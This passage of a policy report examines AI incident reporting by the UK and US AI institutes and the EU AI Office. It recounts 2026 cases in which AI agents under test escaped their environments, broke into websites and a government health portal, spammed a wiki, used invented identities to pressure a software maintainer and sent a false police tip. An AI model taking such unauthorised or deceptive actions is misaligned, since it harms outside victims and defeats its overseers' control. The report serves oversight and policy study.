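| A thief copies a model's weights | Named | Probably in | Probably in | Probably in |
| A model helps someone to make a biological weapon | Named | Named | Probably in | Named |
| A model carries out a cyberattack | Named | Named | Probably in | Named |
| An agent acts outside its instructions | Named | Probably in | Probably in | Unclear |
| A model discriminates against job applicants | Named | Out, as stated | Named | Probably out |
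| A user self-harms after long conversations with a chatbot | Named | Probably out | Unclear | Probably out |
| Deepfakes of a candidate spread before an election | Named | Unclear | Named | Probably out, unless a rival country's AI is involved |
| A model gives a doctor the wrong dose | Unclear | Probably out | Unclear | Probably out |

The change affected discrimination most. Both countries had named it as a subject for their institutes, but in 2025 the British government excluded it and the American government left it out. The medical error was never clearly within the institutes' remit, even in 2023, because both countries have medical regulators and the institutes' founding documents focus on the most advanced general-purpose models.

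The agent matters most for the incidents of 2026. Under the June 2025 statement, CAISI is to look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in the systems of rival countries. If the water company's agent had run on a Chinese model, an analyst could have cited that sentence to justify investigating the stolen password. With an American model, she would have had to argue that an unauthorised login is a cybersecurity matter whoever performs it. That argument is decent, but it applies better to the login than to the three hours without water.

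Whether CAISI studies a model for bias also depends on where the model comes from. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration asked CAISI to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. Two months later, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading party narratives four times as often as the American models it compared them with. So CAISI does measure slanted output, but an American would have little reason to report a slanted American model to it.

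The British entries describe the institute's stated mission, but its researchers have worked more broadly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 has a section on effects on society, including a survey in which about a third of British participants had used AI for emotional support in the past year. The institute now gives its mission as equipping governments with "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". That wording has no mention of security or crime, and could cover all eight incidents if ministers wanted it to.

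### Where the scope widened again

The AI Action Plan appeared seven weeks after CAISI got its new mission, and most of the tasks it gave the centre fitted that mission. CAISI was to join developers in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, look for backdoors and foreign influence in rival countries' systems, and help build and maintain national security tests. The plan also called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its framework for managing AI risks, which confirmed that wider social harm was no longer a priority.

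One task in the plan, building a mature federal capacity for AI incident response, went beyond the June statement. The passage, which Raunak and Cihon quoted at NIST's workshop in May 2026, calls for planning so that, "if systems fail", the effects on critical services and infrastructure are as small as possible. This wording would cover failures that involve no attacker, weapon or foreign model, such as an agent closing a town's water valves by mistake. NIST, including CAISI, was to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries to bring AI into standards and response frameworks. The plan also called for CISA's response playbooks to include a instruction that agencies' security chiefs consult CAISI, among others. CAISI would therefore help write the procedures and advise during an incident, but the plan did not ask it to receive reports from companies.

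NIST took a broad view of the subject at the workshop. NIST says its later report covers attacks on AI systems and "harms that arise from misuse, malfunction, or unintended actions", which would include the wrong dose and possibly the chatbot case. But it invited developers, service providers, incident responders, operators of critical infrastructure, academics, security professionals and officials to the workshop, and the invitation didn't mention patients, consumer groups or civil rights organisations, who would be the most likely to raise everyday harms. NIST's cybersecurity and privacy programme, rather than CAISI, announced the report.

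#### The executive order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which returned to the narrower subject of models' capabilities before release. It gave federal agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework for developers to engage with the government before releasing a model (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The framework would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before their wider release (Washington Examiner, *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, 2026).

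The order gave intelligence and security agencies a larger role in testing. Ropes & Gray (2026) describe classified benchmarks that the NSA administers. DLA Piper's *“Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security” Executive Order* (2026) says the order directs the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security, acting through agencies such as the NSA. The commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI, is not one of the three, although the Washington Examiner lists NIST among the agencies with work to do. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the new testing might build on CAISI's existing evaluations, because CAISI has so much of the government's technical expertise.

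This arrangement might help CAISI investigate a later incident, since the government would have seen the model before its release, but it doesn't create a way to report one. The White House's August framework and its September accord with six companies also focus on testing and on companies' internal controls.

The order also relates to incidents through criminal law, though less obviously. According to Latham & Watkins, it directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, or who use AI agents to obtain data unlawfully for a criminal purpose. Nobody at the water company or the developer had a criminal purpose, so the instruction shouldn't apply to them. But an agent still logged in with someone else's password, and a cautious lawyer would consider the order before advising the developer to describe that login to a federal office.

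#### The guidance of October 2026

CAISI's scope widened most clearly with the voluntary guidance on control incidents, which followed several cases in 2026 of agents escaping the limits of their tests. NIST, NSA and CISA count an action as a control incident if it compromises "explicit or implicit" limits set by the operator. Because implicit limits are included, a login by the water company's agent using passwords it found in shared folders would count, even though the company probably never prohibited this, since no one expected it. The June 2025 statement had left this type of event unclear, but CAISI now has a published definition of it.

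The guidance covers less than the definition suggests. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, though the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy them. It excludes agents that act on an attacker's instructions and models that do harm while doing exactly what their operators asked, as a discriminatory hiring system may. The document attributes the new problem partly to agents' "advanced cyber capabilities", and two of the three agencies behind it work on security. Agents that act on their own seem to have come into CAISI's scope because their behaviour looks like hacking. There is no similar way for self-harm or discrimination to come into scope.

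AISI had less need to widen its scope, because the government never removed loss of control from its mission. In April 2025, two months after the renaming, AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself, such as buying computing power and obtaining its own weights. In July it launched the Alignment Project, which began with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. Both give AISI expertise that would help it understand a report about an agent, but neither involves asking companies for such reports.

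### Arguments for and against a narrow remit

The best practical argument for a narrow remit is that the institutes have few experts. CAISI's budget would pay for fewer than 30 technical employees. People who can tell whether a model's advice on growing a pathogen would work are rare, and the government can't easily find them elsewhere. Complaints about discrimination or medical mistakes can instead go to regulators with decades of experience and legal powers that the institutes lack. In September 2025, for example, the Federal Trade Commission used a power CAISI doesn't have to order seven companies to explain how they monitor their chatbots' effects on children.

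A narrow remit may also help the institutes keep developers' cooperation. A developer can discuss weapons risks with CAISI in confidence, in classified facilities if necessary, and both want to solve the problem. A discussion of political bias is more likely to become a public argument that hurts the developer whatever it says. CAISI has signed agreements with three more developers since its mission changed. This fits the argument but doesn't prove it, since the first two agreements came under the broader mission.

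The change may even have saved the American institute. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, and he could also have closed the institute that grew out of it. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the result as the same core mission under a new name, with support from both parties. Carvao (2025) of the Harvard Kennedy School instead saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all". The documents partly support both views, since testing for weapons and cyber risks continued but other harms disappeared from the list.

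AI Now (2025), an American research organisation, objected to the British institute's new direction. It argued that the institute's partnership with the defence laboratory showed the government turning its attention to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security, where AI Now said these systems carry significant risks of their own. The institute may find it harder to publicise a model's failure in military use if its closest partners want to use the models.

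A narrow remit also leaves out common harms. Far more people talk to chatbots about their troubles than try to make weapons with them, so incidents of harm to users are likely to be much more common. If neither institute collects them, the public record of AI incidents will make rare events look typical. Regulators can take the individual cases, but a medical regulator and an employment regulator may not realise that their cases involve the same model.

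Institutes also have a technical reason to collect these cases, because the same fault can lead to very different harms. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. That weakness is dangerous for a suicidal teenager, and it might also help someone who spends hours coaxing a model towards a recipe for nerve gas. An institute that rejects the teenager's case because self-harm is outside its mission loses evidence about a safeguard it is supposed to test. It would learn more by sorting reports by what went wrong in the model and leaving the question of who was harmed to other agencies. Reading more reports would be a real burden on a small office, although staff could pass most of them on quickly.

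The speed of the changes is itself a problem. In Britain, Kyle announced the new focus in Munich and made his statement to Parliament ten days later. In the United States, the planned name included "safety" on 29 May but no longer did by 3 June. Neither government needed a vote, because neither institute has a statutory basis. The House bill that would give the American centre a statutory basis would also rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation (House Science Committee, 2026).

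The same flexibility let CAISI publish guidance on agents within months of the incidents that prompted it, whereas a body with a fixed statutory list of subjects might have had to wait for Congress. But a recipient of incident reports needs more stability than a research team does. To look for patterns, it has to compare this year's reports with those from five years ago, which only works if it has collected the same kinds of event throughout. Developers also have to write internal rules about what their engineers must report and to whom. A developer that based those rules on the American institute's mission in 2023 would have had to rewrite them in 2025 and probably again in October 2026.

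## Who was told about the AI agent incidents of 2026?

Several times in 2026, AI agents in training or testing took unauthorised actions against real websites and people. There is little public sign that developers told a government about these incidents before the news came out. The best-documented exception is OpenAI's email to an Australian agency, sent 84 days after an OpenAI agent broke into the agency's website. Nobody has disclosed that AISI received a report of any of these incidents, but one of AISI's own tests caused an incident in July.

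In the table, "none named" means that the developer may have told an authority in confidence but has not said so publicly.

| Date | What happened | Who found it | Authority told | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | Agents, very probably OpenAI's, attacked the software library RubyGems | RubyGems staff; outside researchers later linked it to OpenAI | None named | Attack: 12 May. Link to OpenAI: September |
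| 11 May to 2 July | OpenAI's agents took over a dormant wiki as a message board | A moderator saw spam; outside researchers identified the agents. OpenAI also knew, from an unknown date | None named | 4 September |
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health portal | OpenAI, by 12 August | Services Australia, 10 September | 24 September |
| July | OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July | None named | Break-in: 16 July. OpenAI's role: 21 July |
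| Unknown | Two more OpenAI models escaped their tests | Unknown | None named | 4 August |
| July | An Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police | Anthropic, in late September | Philadelphia police, some time after that | Autumn |
| 25 to 28 July | Agents in an AISI test acted against real people and organisations | AISI, 28 July | None named outside AISI | 4 August |

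### Two incidents that outsiders traced to OpenAI

RubyGems is a public library of software packages for the Ruby programming language. On 12 May a member of its security team announced a major malicious attack, and the maintainers stopped accepting new accounts. Four months later, the researchers Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx reported that the attackers were very likely OpenAI's agents. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, was most convinced by the agents' resemblance to others OpenAI had already acknowledged as its own. OpenAI said the agents' tasks were benign, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*. That may well be true, but an agent with a harmless task can still do harm, as the water company's agent did. On 15 September OpenAI was still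 looking into the report, according to Kovacs (2026) in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*.

The researchers said that OpenAI had never told RubyGems it was responsible. Willison thought that OpenAI had either failed to find the attack in its own records, even after two similar incidents, or known about it and decided to say nothing. A legal duty to report would help only in the second case, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed.

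The agents in the wiki incident left dated edits, so its timeline is clearer. They began with test posts on one wiki on 11 May and moved on 24 May to DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. On 2 June a moderator started clearing up what looked like spam. The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June and stopped on 22 June. Another burst of edits followed on 1 and 2 July. Willison presumes that the edits stopped on 22 June because OpenAI had shut the agents down. If so, somebody at OpenAI knew that something was wrong more than two months before the public did.

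On 4 September a group led by the Nightingale Collective published its evidence. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers had found roughly 17,000 posts on a wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the incident publicly, and promised a framework for reporting such behaviour. CTech, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. A few days later Fortune (2026) reported new data showing that the agents had reached 12 more websites. OpenAI had previously said that its agents had targeted sites besides Hugging Face, but had given details only of the Hugging Face attack.

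These two incidents support the case for a recipient with technical staff. By early June, the RubyGems team and the wiki's moderator each had evidence of strange automated activity, but apparently neither knew that AI agents were behind it. An analyst who saw both sets of evidence might have connected the incidents that month. The researchers who connected them in September worked largely from public traces, so doing this didn't require legal powers. But the analyst would have needed reports of both incidents, and a volunteer who deletes spam from an old German wiki has no obvious reason to send one to a government.

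British officials also had an interest in the RubyGems attack. Many of the packages were designed to collect public data from UK government websites, and one agent left a comment that mentioned documents from Southwark, a London council. There is no public record of OpenAI or RubyGems telling AISI about the attack.

### Hugging Face and the other test escapes

OpenAI's fullest account of any of these events is *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). In July, during tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July without OpenAI's help, and OpenAI's own security alert came three days later. OpenAI staff connected the two on 20 July, and by the end of 21 July they had told both Hugging Face and the public.

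OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an unauthorised message board inside the company's systems, and agents reaching the internet when they shouldn't have. The managers who responded to a related outage in early July did not receive this information, so they repaired the system and restarted the tests. An outside recipient can't make up for this kind of failure, because a company's incident team can't report a warning to a government until it has received the warning itself.

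OpenAI was much quicker to report a software flaw that the agents had exploited in a product made by another company, JFrog. It had notified JFrog by 8 July, four days after the outage began. Software companies have long had a routine for telling each other about vulnerabilities, but they had no similar routine for reporting an agent that ignores its limits.

In its August account, OpenAI names the security company CrowdStrike as an adviser and describes a separate investigation by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit research groups. It does not name any government body that it told. OpenAI has a testing agreement with CAISI, so it could have told CAISI in confidence, but nobody has confirmed that it did.

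California's reporting law was already in force, and the Hugging Face incident may have been reportable under it. The law's closest category covers models that deceive their developers. OpenAI's agents got around controls, but it is debatable whether they did so by deception. If the law applied and OpenAI discovered the incident on 19 July, its report was due by 3 August. Such reports are confidential, so outsiders can't yet tell whether OpenAI sent one. It is also debatable whether EU law required reports of these events.

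On 4 August, OpenAI described two more models that had escaped their tests, according to Constantin's *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026). Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that AISI and a second testing organisation announced incidents the same day. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, published its own findings ten days later and promised a white paper, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

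Anthropic had also reported incidents by early August. The Philadelphia police were the victim of the false tip it found in September, and they were also the authority to notify. Anthropic reported the visa applications to the US government in October.

### The Australian health portal

The Australian case has the best public record, because in November a minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in parliament. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the timeline from them.

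Early on 19 June Australian time (18 June in the United States), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare health scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, saying it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records and offering a briefing.

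The email went to an address for security tips from the public. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day, and almost 36 hours passed before anyone read the message. Staff began checking the claim after the weekend, on Monday, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, 15 September. They told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency, that day, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which cites the Guardian. The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's own AI Safety Institute were not told until nine days after the email. Services Australia didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The government made the breach public two days later, as CNA's *Australia says OpenAI agent breached government health data portal* (2026) reported.

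From the breach to the announcement took 98 days:

| Stage | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | up to 55 | Better monitoring by the developer |
| OpenAI knew but had not told Australia | at least 29 | A legal deadline |
| The government knew, or had the email, but had not told the public | 14 | A staffed office that expects such reports |

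Changing the recipient would therefore have affected the shortest stage most. It might also have shortened the middle stage a little, if OpenAI's staff had known whom to call and trusted them. OpenAI later said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account after completing its investigation, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It had at least one good opportunity to do so. Bot Mutiny reports that Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September, and that Marles said Altman did not mention the breach.

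Staff at Australia's AI Safety Institute would presumably have understood at once that an email about an OpenAI model attacking a government website was urgent, and would have had questions about the model, which Services Australia took 12 days to ask. But they couldn't have checked or repaired the portal, so they would still have had to pass the report to Services Australia. The delay shows the need for a recipient that knows whom to call, which could be an AI safety institute or a national cybersecurity agency.

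The breach had political consequences in Australia that the other incidents have not had. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and it plans AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

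### Did calling the incidents research keep them out of reporting channels?

It probably contributed, though there is no direct evidence that anyone at OpenAI chose a label to avoid reporting. When OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident, it said the industry lacked clear standards for disclosing *misalignment*, the researchers' term for a model pursuing goals its developer didn't intend. Researchers usually wait until they understand misalignment before publishing. That is sensible for a finding about a model, but it works badly when the model has broken into someone's website, because the owner needs to know immediately. OpenAI's decision to finish its investigation before telling Australia is consistent with this practice.

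The team's email to Services Australia instead reported a "security vulnerability". It went to the inbox for such reports, where staff checked whether the flaw was real. It was, but the email also described an incident. A report that an outsider has found a flaw in a website should not go into the same queue as a report that an outsider has already used one to read files.

Governments also adopted the language of research. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published a notice describing the Hugging Face break-in as "testing conducted by OpenAI". The directorate didn't know that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian portal five weeks earlier. If its officials had thought of the event as a break-in by agents that might have other victims, they might have asked OpenAI whether any were in Australia. OpenAI may not have known the answer in July, but the question could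 have prompted it to search Australian sites first.

There are other plausible explanations for the silence. Companies dislike embarrassment, and their lawyers often advise them to wait. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident within two days of detecting the problem, even though it also happened during research, but by then the victim had already announced the break-in and would have found out who was responsible fairly soon. The clearest difference between the incidents OpenAI disclosed quickly and the others is that somebody else had already drawn public attention to them. The RubyGems attack is an exception, since it was public from the first day and OpenAI still didn't come forward.

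Legal definitions can make the label matter more. California's category for deceptive models excludes behaviour that appears in a test designed to provoke it. A test of hacking ability isn't designed to make a model deceive its developer, so the exception probably wouldn't cover the Hugging Face case, but a company's lawyer could argue that it does. The federal guidance of October 2026 avoids this problem because it defines a control incident by what the agent did, so the wiki, portal and Hugging Face cases would all seem to qualify.

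### AISI's own incident

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a test that went wrong in its own research environment. The institute was comparing two *cyber ranges*, simulated computer networks that it uses to measure how well a model can hack. It tested seven models in a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, an agent left the exercise and acted against real people or organisations on the internet.

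AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond the agents' tasks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and some agents reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

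In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, which would make these events near misses under most definitions. It also wrote that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

**How AISI designed the test.** AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access, so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking, which it can do as a trusted testing partner. It therefore says that this was not an escape, and that no agent tried to break out of its isolated machine into AISI's other systems. But AISI accepts a good deal of responsibility for what happened:

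- It had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and did not review that judgement quickly enough as models improved.
- It had not told the agents to leave real people and outside systems alone, because this hadn't seemed necessary with models trained to behave well.
- In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. Other agents went beyond the task even with correct instructions, so the mistake explains only part of the behaviour.
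- Nobody was watching the agents live. AISI's general security monitoring caught the problem on the fourth day, when it flagged data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from.

AISI's staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes of the alert on the morning of 28 July. They stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. Before publishing, AISI told GitHub, which hosts the software project. They worked together to remove what the agent had left and to notify the users the agent had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties and began working with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation. AISI does not mention telling a regulator, the police or Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Ministers presumably knew, since the institute belongs to a government department.

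In response to the incident, AISI is adding finer network controls to its cyber ranges, and its staff will have to justify internet access for each test instead of granting it by default. It is introducing monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. It is also searching past tests for similar behaviour it may have missed. METR agreed in principle to review the incident independently, but the two had not settled the scope when AISI published.

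AISI published its first account seven days after discovery. OpenAI's first statement about Hugging Face came sooner after discovery, but its full report took another five weeks. AISI's first account gave the number of runs, the results for both models and a list of its own mistakes, which is more than any developer in the table is known to have offered so soon. Disclosure was easier for AISI because it has no customers or shareholders to alarm and the agent's activity was already partly visible on GitHub. Still, being this open about its own failures would put AISI in a good position to ask companies to do the same.

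### Can a body that tests models also receive reports about them?

AISI would have been a strange recipient for a report of its own incident. The facts it collected can support two explanations. Anthropic could argue that AISI had removed the filters, opened the internet and sometimes set an impossible task. AISI could answer that a well-behaved model shouldn't invent identities to deceive a stranger even under those conditions. In its published account, AISI gives weight to both explanations and describes the evidence as mixed on whether the agent understood that its actions were real. But if the two organisations disagreed about the cause, AISI would be a party to the dispute, and it would need Anthropic's cooperation for its next test.

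The more common conflict of interest would involve a model that AISI had tested and found no problem with. Suppose AISI had tested the water company's model in the spring and found no tendency to take passwords. When the report about the care home arrives, the person best able to read the logs is the evaluator who ran that test. She also has a reason to hope that the exposed password was to blame, because otherwise her test missed something. Even if she is completely honest, she may look harder for evidence that the exposed password was to blame than for evidence that the model tends to take passwords.

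This could easily happen with Mythos 5. AISI helped test the model's safeguards before its release in June, and seven weeks later discovered the unauthorised actions in its own test. AISI had switched off some of those safeguards for the July test, so the results don't show that its earlier work was wrong. But if a customer's copy did something similar with the safeguards on, AISI would have to decide whether its own testing had been good enough.

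A rule that AISI must hand its own incidents to someone else would cause little disruption, because it should rarely apply, and the planned METR review is an informal version of it. Extending the rule to every model an institute has tested would be far more disruptive. The institutes have tested so many leading models that they would probably have to hand over most incidents involving those models, which are the incidents where their knowledge is most useful. A separate incident team within each institute could reduce the conflict of interest, though CAISI would struggle to staff one.

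Testing also affects what an institute regards as normal. AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in tests of advanced models, and most of the incidents in the table happened during training or testing. An institute that received reports of them would often be judging methods it uses itself. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a hacking test. Four days later, agents in an AISI hacking test began acting against real people. The agents had open internet access, and nobody was monitoring them live.

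## How does the EU AI Office combine receiving, testing and enforcing?

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, receives incident reports from developers of the most advanced models, can test those models, and enforces the rules that apply to them. No other body described so far does all three. The office gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, but it has already asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information than they had volunteered about their agents' attacks that summer. Its main weakness as a recipient is the legal definition of a reportable incident. Legislators wrote the definition with other kinds of AI in mind, and it may not cover those attacks.

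### Who has to report, and how soon?

Since 2 August 2025, Article 55(1)(c) of the AI Act (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*) has required developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report the relevant information to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must include possible corrective measures and, where appropriate, also tell national authorities. The office must keep what it receives confidential, including trade secrets. As of July 2025, only the EU and China had adopted mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI, according to Wei and Heim.

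The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three American state laws. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, covers these models in a chapter on safety and security. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, so the office may receive reports from many more companies than they assumed.

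The Act requires reporting "without undue delay", and the Code specifies the number of days. A company that doesn't sign the Code, such as Meta, which declined in 2025, must still report, and must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of meeting that duty.

### What counts as a serious incident?

Article 3(49) of the Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

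- a death, or serious damage to someone's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper (2025) noted that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, and that industry had criticised the resulting confusion.

In some ways the definition is much broader than the American ones. One death or one serious injury is enough, and the Code counts harm to mental health. A developer might have to report that a user self-harmed after long conversations with a chatbot, or that a model unlawfully discriminated against job applicants. The British and American institutes moved away from both subjects in 2025.

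The definition is narrower for near misses and for harm that someone quickly repairs. Suppose the invented water company is in Belgium. Its agent disrupted critical infrastructure by cutting off a care home's water, but the supply returned after three hours, so the disruption was hardly irreversible. If no resident became seriously ill, the developer could reasonably conclude that it had nothing to report. The bakery and law firm cases are even less likely to count.

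The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. It calls for data on near misses only in a report on a serious incident to which they seem connected. So if a resident of the care home had died, the AI Office would probably have learned about the law firm too.

### From first report to final report

Under the Code, the deadline for the first report depends on the harm and runs from the day the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. The developer must report if a link between the model and the harm is reasonably likely.

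| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the copying of model weights out of secure storage | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The order of the deadlines makes more sense for stopping harm that may spread than for hearing about the gravest harms first. A failing power grid or a continuing cyberattack needs attention within days, whereas the cause of a death may take longer to establish. New York and Illinois will require a report of a death caused by a loss of control within 72 hours, and sooner if people are still in danger.

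The first report gives the incident's dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model involved and the evidence of its involvement. The developer also describes its own response, recommends what the authorities should do and notes anything it doesn't yet know. Until the incident is resolved, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks.

The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. It adds an analysis of the root cause, including the inputs the model received, the outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. It also covers any related patterns, such as near misses. For example, a developer that realises on 1 March that its model carried out a serious cyberattack must report by 6 March and send an update by 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. An incident counts as resolved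 once the developer has taken steps to repair the harm and reduce the related risks. The developer is the first to judge whether it has done this, so a slow developer could delay its final report for a long time.

This is far more than the "short and plain statement" that California requires. The Code also deals with two problems that an institute without legal powers can't solve. Developers must keep what they gather about incidents for at least five years, because the evidence may otherwise "be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" before anyone notices the harm. They must also look for incidents in sources such as police and media reports, social media and incident databases, and tell customers and users how to report them.

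The Commission published a form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Its fields follow the Code's list. The law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, points out that the form has no field for whether a report is the first, an update or the last, which an office that handles many reports would want to know. The Commission says that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. The firm compares this to EU data protection law, under which notifying a data breach doesn't automatically lead to a penalty, but adds that it is not yet clear whether the principle will hold in practice.

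### Incidents involving high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act sets a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These providers report to national market surveillance authorities, which check that products follow EU rules, instead of to the AI Office. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* points out that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 does not cover the duty in Article 55. The two duties use the same definition of a serious incident but apply to different companies. If a recruitment firm builds a tool on another company's model and the tool discriminates, the firm would report to its national authority, and the model's developer might have to report to the AI Office.

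The EU has in effect postponed the national half of this arrangement. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July 2026, amends the Act so that the main rules on high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amendment doesn't list Article 73 among the postponed provisions, but it does postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 has little to apply to until those rules take effect.

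The amendment also gives the AI Office some of the reports that would otherwise have gone to national authorities. A company that develops both the model and a high-risk system built on it must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which must promptly pass the information to the authority in the country where the company or its representative is based. A technical institute would also need this kind of referral duty.

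Critical infrastructure is one of several exceptions, so reports about a high-risk system at a water company would still go to a national authority. The repair agent probably wouldn't qualify as high-risk anyway, because under the amendment's preamble, a system intended only for automation or efficiency does not perform a safety function. That makes sense for most scheduling software, but less sense for this agent, which could reach the valves.

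### Powers since August 2026

The Commission couldn't enforce the reporting duty during its first year. The delay was meant to give developers time to work with the AI Office, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The office can now use four main powers over general-purpose models.

The EU AI Office can request documents and information. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a developer that doesn't respond, or whose answer is incomplete or misleading, can face a fine. In the water company's case, the office could ask for the logs that CAISI has no power to demand. It would have to connect the request to the developer's compliance with the Act, because the power is meant for supervising developers, not for investigating accidents in general.

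If the information isn't sufficient, or if a panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, the office can evaluate the model itself. It can appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. In 2026 the European Commission adopted a regulation on how to run these evaluations. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* describes an earlier draft that allowed access to a model's weights and the infrastructure that hosts it. An analyst with that access could rerun the repair job under almost any conditions.

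The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, and can restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market. CAISI and AISI can only recommend such steps, and the American government had to use export controls to get Fable 5 switched off in June.

Finally, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 101* requires the breach to be intentional or negligent. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million for a violation of California's law.

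The 2026 amendment adds stronger powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, with some exceptions. The systems covered could include a developer's own chatbot or agent product. Officials can enter the company's premises, copy records, question staff and order it to retain data. But the premises must be in the EU, and for most American developers the relevant engineers and records are probably in California.

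The EU AI Act Newsletter reports that the office has relied mainly on technical discussions with developers about compliance since 2025, and that it will use its formal powers when those discussions are insufficient. Its everyday work may therefore look much like AISI's, except that developers know the office can use those powers if they refuse to cooperate.

### Did the Hugging Face and RubyGems attacks have to be reported?

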